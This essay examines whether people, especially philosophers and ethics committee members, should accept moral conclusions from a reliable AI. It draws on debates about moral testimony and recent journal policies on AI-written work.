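Suppose AI does settle what makes actions right. A system with an excellent record reports that a certain moral theory is true, and that the theory implies a pig's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a human. The argument is 900 pages long. Thirty specialists have worked through it and found no mistakes, but hardly anyone else can follow it. Ruth, who sits on a hospital committee that approves medical experiments, believes the answer because she knows how reliable the system is.

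Ruth has good evidence that the system is reliable, so she plausibly *knows* that the theory is true, whereas if she had chosen it by tossing a coin, she would have only a true belief. People who can't follow a page of the Lean-checked 2026 proof know that the Riemann hypothesis is true in much the same way. But Ruth doesn't understand why the theory is true, and according to the understanding objection, that understanding is what philosophy is for.

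### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Philosophers discuss cases like Ruth's as "moral testimony", which means learning a moral claim from someone else. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

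Hills accepts that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which Hills describes as a group of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work out what to think about similar cases.

The last of these matters most to Ruth's committee. Suppose a researcher wants to keep pigs in bare pens for a year, where they will be bored but not in pain. Ruth can't tell whether the 900-page argument depends on something special about pain or covers any bad experience, so she has to ask the system again. Omar, another committee member and one of the thirty specialists, can work this out himself because he knows what each step requires.

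So Ruth gains surprisingly little from believing the theory. If she had learned only that right actions follow principles nobody could reasonably reject, she would still need to find out which principles those are. The system's verdicts on particular experiments are much more useful to her.

Hills also thinks that good people do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and can justify their actions to others. But Ruth can only tell a disappointed patient that a reliable system recommended against the experiment. Hills concludes that people usually have strong reasons not to settle moral questions by taking someone's word.

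David Enoch disagrees in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), because people who insist on using their own judgement may put others at risk. Suppose Ruth would judge 70 out of 100 proposals correctly by herself, while the system would judge 90 correctly. If she relied on her own judgement, she would make 20 more mistakes, and patients and pigs would suffer for them. Understanding may be valuable, but it is hard to justify gaining it in a way that harms others. This argument seems right about Ruth, but it has less force against a philosopher whose mistakes affect no one else.

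In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why this kind of deference seems odd. She distinguishes relying on someone for ordinary facts from relying on them for a moral conclusion when one already has the facts. Nobody would mind if Ruth took the system's word that pigs feel pain. Many people would find it strange if she knew everything relevant about the pigs and the patients and still needed the system to tell her that the experiment was wrong. Yet if there are moral facts, some people or machines should be better than others at finding them, as in any other subject.

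One explanation McGrath discusses is that nobody can independently check a supposed moral expert's record, as they could check a weather forecaster's. This is the checking objection as it applies to someone who wants advice. In Enoch's main example, he disagreed with a friend about several wars and later came to think the friend was right. Ruth could look for a similar pattern in her disagreements with the system. But a system that was merely persuasive would produce the same pattern, since she would keep coming to agree with it.

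Another possible explanation is that there are no moral facts to report. Loi, in the June 2026 version of *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, points out that expressivists take moral claims to express attitudes rather than describe facts. If they are right, it is unclear what the system's record was a record of. An expressivist could still use AI to find out which of their attitudes conflict, but would have less reason to let it choose between those attitudes.

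### The cure for a deadly disease

The philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos asked on Facebook what people would think of a medical journal that rejected a paper because AI had written it, even though the paper contained the cure for a deadly disease. He assumed everyone would call this a grave error, and wondered why philosophy should be different. The psychologist Paul Bloom took up the comparison. Bloom, in *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, considers a milder case in which a human remains the author and AI helps with ideas, literature, objections and prose:

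1. Philosophy, like cancer research, is worth doing well.
2. Scholars who take such work seriously should use the best tools available, unless the tools have substantial costs.
3. AI will sometimes make a paper better, in the sense that experts who compared versions without knowing their origin would prefer the one written with AI.
4. So it would be irresponsible to refuse AI in those cases if its costs were small.

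Bloom says the refusal is like deliberately choosing the second-best statistical test. He excuses people who believe AI does serious harm, for example to the environment or to human thinking, unless their work is as important as curing a deadly disease. He isn't sure line 3 is true very often yet. He took all of a human reader's advice on a draft of the post and ignored most of ChatGPT's.

In the polemic Leiter published, Kaufman treats the cancer comparison as a sign that his colleagues have forgotten what philosophy is. The two cases do differ, because a drug can cure a patient who has no idea how it works, while a philosophical paper normally helps its readers only if they follow it. Someone who read only the last line of the 900 pages would know no more than Ruth.

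But a reader who follows a good argument by an AI understands it as well as if a person had written it. The understanding objection therefore counts against taking an AI's conclusions on trust, but it gives philosophers no particular reason to reject an AI's paper if they can follow it.

One view is that philosophy is a conversation between people. Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief of the journal *Ethics*, defended this view in the comments on Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. He values people coming to understand the world by exchanging their own ideas, and cares about where an idea came from as well as whether it is good. Kaufman likewise complains that philosophers with two dozen colleagues down the corridor now prefer to sit alone with a chatbot. These are good reasons to talk to colleagues but weaker reasons to ignore an argument that came from somewhere else, since philosophers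 also spend a lot of time arguing with Aristotle, who can't reply. Portmore could answer that Aristotle, unlike a chatbot, meant what he wrote.

Others value philosophy as an activity. One person who replied to Pinillos wouldn't use AI for the same reason they wouldn't look up the answer to today's Wordle. Bloom answers that serious scholars have to give up certain pleasures. Avram Hiller, commenting on the *Ethics* policy, thought that people who put the process above the result were treating philosophy as a kind of game even though its questions matter to humanity.

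Wordle may be an unfair comparison. A commenter on Bloom's post distinguishes weightlifting from forklifting. A forklift is the right tool for moving a heavy load, but it won't make the driver any stronger. The philosophy department at Trinity College in Connecticut evidently sees its courses as weightlifting. Weinberg (2026), in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*, reports that the department has forbidden students to use AI for any purpose, even to summarise the reading, because philosophy is meant to cultivate their own ability to think, write and live ethically. The faculty reportedly voted for this unanimously. Linacre remembers an early class in moral philosophy that seriously discussed whether natural parents are the right people to bring up children. A "yes" from a chatbot would have saved the class an hour, but it would have defeated the purpose of the discussion, which was for the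 students to think the question through themselves.

Bloom agrees that students shouldn't have AI write their papers, so the disagreement is about professionals. A philosopher who commented on his post wants to develop a point of view as well as find out what is true, and won't hand over the thinking to an AI "even if the subcontractor is better at it". That seems reasonable, but it is less clear why it should stop anyone else from reading the AI's work.

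Loi compares this disagreement to one about the rules of sport. Someone who completes a marathon on roller skates hasn't run a marathon, but football would still be football if matches lasted 80 minutes. Philosophers have never agreed on whether thinking for oneself is essential to philosophy, as running is to a marathon, or a rule that could change, like the length of a match. Socrates and Kierkegaard would have called it essential. But according to legend, the first marathon runner was bringing Athens news of a battle, and the Athenians would have wanted the news however he travelled. People who want an answer to a philosophical question may likewise not mind how it was reached.

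### Deciding by Friday

Ruth is more like the Athenians than like a runner. Suppose her committee votes on Friday and she is 70% confident that an experiment on pigs is acceptable. The system, which gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the experiment is acceptable or not, reports that it is wrong. Her confidence that it is acceptable should fall to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.21.$$

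She can do this without reading any of the 900 pages, and she should probably vote against the experiment. A philosopher who wanted to know *why* the experiment was wrong could do the same calculation and still not know.

The two aren't completely different, though. If a government banned such experiments, it would owe some explanation to the patients who had hoped for a treatment, and an AI's track record wouldn't give them any reasons they could dispute. Somebody would also have to know how far the argument extends in order to decide whether the law covers boredom, fish and insects. A decision-maker can leave much of this understanding to advisers, but still needs some of it.

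Philosophers regularly take other people's word, relying on neuroscientists for facts about the brain and on logicians for theorems. A philosopher could also defer to the system's conclusion about pigs and use it to try to understand what follows for fish.

Martin Peterson, another commenter on the *Ethics* policy, thinks some of the problems discussed in that journal urgently need solving. He imagined an AI checking an argument too complex for any human to grasp in full detail. Another commenter replied that language models weren't reliable enough for this, although a proof-checking program might be. If models became reliable enough, philosophers could accept the result, but they would be in Ruth's position with nobody like Omar to ask.

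### Is human authorship a reason to read something?

In July 2026 Schwitzgebel gave a different reason to care who wrote a text. His argument, which Daily Nous quotes at length, is about deciding what to read:

1. Readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence of a text's quality besides the text itself.
2. Human experts think better than language models about their own subjects, and their choice of words reflects things they may not even know they are sensitive to.
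3. So the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that it deserves attention.

He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But he doesn't think it is enough for an expert to approve an AI's draft, because agreeing with a sentence takes less thought than writing one, and it is easy to overlook an imprecise word. So he thinks journals, whose approval is supposed to be evidence of quality, should reject AI-written submissions, though he isn't against all use of AI in writing.

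Editors' experience gives the argument some support. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says that AI gives articles a sheen while the underlying argument "isn't quite there". A reader who posts on Daily Nous as Meme used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense with enough effort, but has no such confidence in one by Claude.

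Dale E. Miller objected that this doesn't tell journals what to do. Human authorship is useful evidence about a random paper on the internet, he argued, but publication in *Ethics* is already strong evidence that a paper is worth reading. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that published papers vary widely in quality, so it still helps to know that a respected philosopher wrote one. Miller agreed, but wasn't sure it would help to know that an author he had never heard of was human.

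The argument depends on line 2, which is a claim about how good AI is now. Suppose a reader has time for 20 papers a month, and 1 in 5 papers by human experts is worth reading, compared with 1 in 50 by AI. Twenty human papers will contain about four good ones, while twenty AI papers will probably contain none. If AI improves until 1 in 3 of its papers is worth reading, twenty of them will contain six or seven good ones. By Schwitzgebel's reasoning, the reader should then prefer papers by AI and count human authorship slightly against a paper.

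Part of the argument would survive even if AI became very reliable. Someone who spends six months on a paper must have thought the subject was worth the time, but a paper that AI wrote in ten minutes doesn't provide that evidence. Very reliable AI could therefore still produce a flood of correct papers that nobody needs. Better arguments would also worsen a problem raised by Patrick Lin, another commenter, who skips AI-assisted contributions to online discussions partly because people can use AI to produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

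### What the journals decided

The journal *Ethics* announced its AI policy in December 2025. Authors may use AI but must disclose any AI-generated text or other content. The journal won't accept AI as an author, because a program can't take responsibility for what a paper asserts. A commenter asked how this would apply to posthumous papers. The editors warn that a human philosopher may have thought of a chatbot's objection first, so an author who uses the objection may have to find that person. Because the editors value human creativity, they may consider a paper less publishable if its ideas came from elsewhere.

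Most of this is about credit and responsibility. Only the preference for human ideas comes close to the objection about understanding, and it applies only when other things are equal. Portmore acknowledged that the journal can't detect undisclosed AI use, but added that it can't detect authors who steal their students' ideas either. Eli Alshanetsky, responding to Schwitzgebel, thinks the comparison with plagiarism fails because a plagiarist's source can be found. He fears that a requirement of human authorship would depend on pledges and editors' hunches, which would favour authors the editors already trust.

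*Philosophy & Public Affairs* went further in August 2026, banning AI-authored content after it had published Goldstein's article, most of which Claude wrote. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, announced the ban. Daily Nous reported the reasoning that journals don't only spread new knowledge, which can be done in many other ways, but also identify talented researchers and give them credentials that are hard to provide otherwise.

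This would be a reason to exclude even a perfect AI whose arguments everyone could follow. It implies only that the arguments belong somewhere else, not that they are bad or that people shouldn't read them. It would no longer hold if universities found another way to decide whom to hire.

Eva and colleagues had already argued against putting credentials first. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They expect most people to agree that a journal should publish it. If Bob builds a career on such papers but is a terrible philosopher when awake, that is a problem for hiring committees. In another case, editors accept a paper and then discover that it will transform an undergraduate's career prospects. The editors should ignore this, so advancing careers can't be the main purpose of journals.

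That last step needs more justification. A driving examiner should ignore whether a candidate needs a licence for work, but the test exists to license drivers. One sleepwriter would do little harm, but a hiring committee that received 200 applications from sleepwriters would learn very little from their publications.

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt do want people to stay involved. Under their Sponsorship Model, a journal would consider an AI-written paper only if at least one human had checked it as carefully as they would check their own work and vouched for its quality. The paper would then go through normal review. Its byline might be something like "Bard via Laura and Bill" (Bard was an older Google chatbot). To prevent a flood of submissions, journals could limit each philosopher to sponsoring one paper a year, require three sponsors per paper, or bar sponsors from submitting their own work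 to the same journal for a year.

These limits would restore some of the evidence that is lost when writing takes little effort. A philosopher who can sponsor only one paper a year has a reason to choose an important one. But Schwitzgebel's point about nodding along applies to sponsors too, who might overlook a gap they would have noticed if they had tried to write the argument themselves. Journals could test for this by planting errors in some AI-written papers and counting how many the sponsors catch.

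Udo Schuklenk, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, would give editors even less to do. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) thinks they should judge the work, hold a named guarantor accountable for it, and leave hiring committees to investigate who deserves the credit. In *Strokovna revija*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* similarly sees no reason to reject a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the journal's standards.

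In 2027 the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer its usual prize in philosophy of mind and a one-time prize for essays that may be written with AI. According to *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026), entrants for the new prize must remove anything that would reveal whether they used AI. The judges will therefore lack the evidence Schwitzgebel thinks they need.

The foundation is also paying for a conference in New York in April 2027, where the editors of *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, *Mind* and other journals will discuss a coordinated response (Weinberg 2026, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*).

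### When mathematicians have the answer

Mathematicians already have answers from AI that few people understand. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but complained that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, although solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

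A problem is a good proxy if people can solve it only by developing ideas that are useful elsewhere. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and one of the judges of the AI Philosophy Competition, commented on Schwitzgebel's post that he had heard AI proofs produce fewer reusable ideas, though he wasn't sure this was accurate. If it is, AI could solve the famous conjectures without adding much to what mathematicians can do next.

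Philosophers have more reason to worry than mathematicians, who can safely build on a theorem that Lean has checked even if nobody understands it. Lean couldn't check whether the premises of the 900 pages about pigs are true. Understanding the argument is also the best way for people to find out whether something has gone wrong.

Still, having an answer is better than not having one. The philosopher Daniel Greco argues (in Weinberg 2026, *Mini-Heap*) that if people lose something significant when AI beats them to a discovery, they seem to gain something significant too. Otherwise, being beaten to it would hardly be worth regretting.

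### Learning from the answer

People may also come to understand an answer that they didn't find. The understanding objection assumes that nobody can understand something by having someone else do the thinking, which is true if they're only told the conclusion. But nearly everyone who understands why justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge learned it from Gettier or a teacher. They still had to think through his example of Smith and the ten coins.

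A good teacher can even know the answer and hold it back. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are 2 feet long. The boy suggests doubling the sides, but this gives 16 square feet when he needs 8. He tries sides of 3 feet and gets 9. Socrates then draws a diagonal across the original square, and the boy works out that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Socrates asks very leading questions, but the boy does some of the thinking and can see why the answer is correct. An AI could teach Ruth this way, giving her much of what Kaufman wants from a Socratic exercise, though not the human company.

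We could use Hills's list of abilities to test whether the teaching works. After lessons on the 900-page argument, Ruth would have to explain it in her own words and apply it to bored pigs and to fish, without the system's help. Omar and the other specialists could mark her answers. If she did well, she would have learned to do more than repeat the argument's conclusion.

She might still have learned to apply a mistaken theory very well. Researchers could therefore have the system teach a second group a seriously flawed version of the argument. If that group felt just as enlightened and nobody found the flaw, people should be wary of the feeling that an AI has helped them understand something.

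Some arguments may also be impossible to teach in this way. A good teacher might reduce the 900 pages to ninety, but the argument might instead depend on hundreds of comparisons that nobody can keep in mind at once. A person could then check every step and still not see why the conclusion was true. Ruth would have to go on taking the system's word for it, and Omar might realise that he didn't understand it much better than she did.
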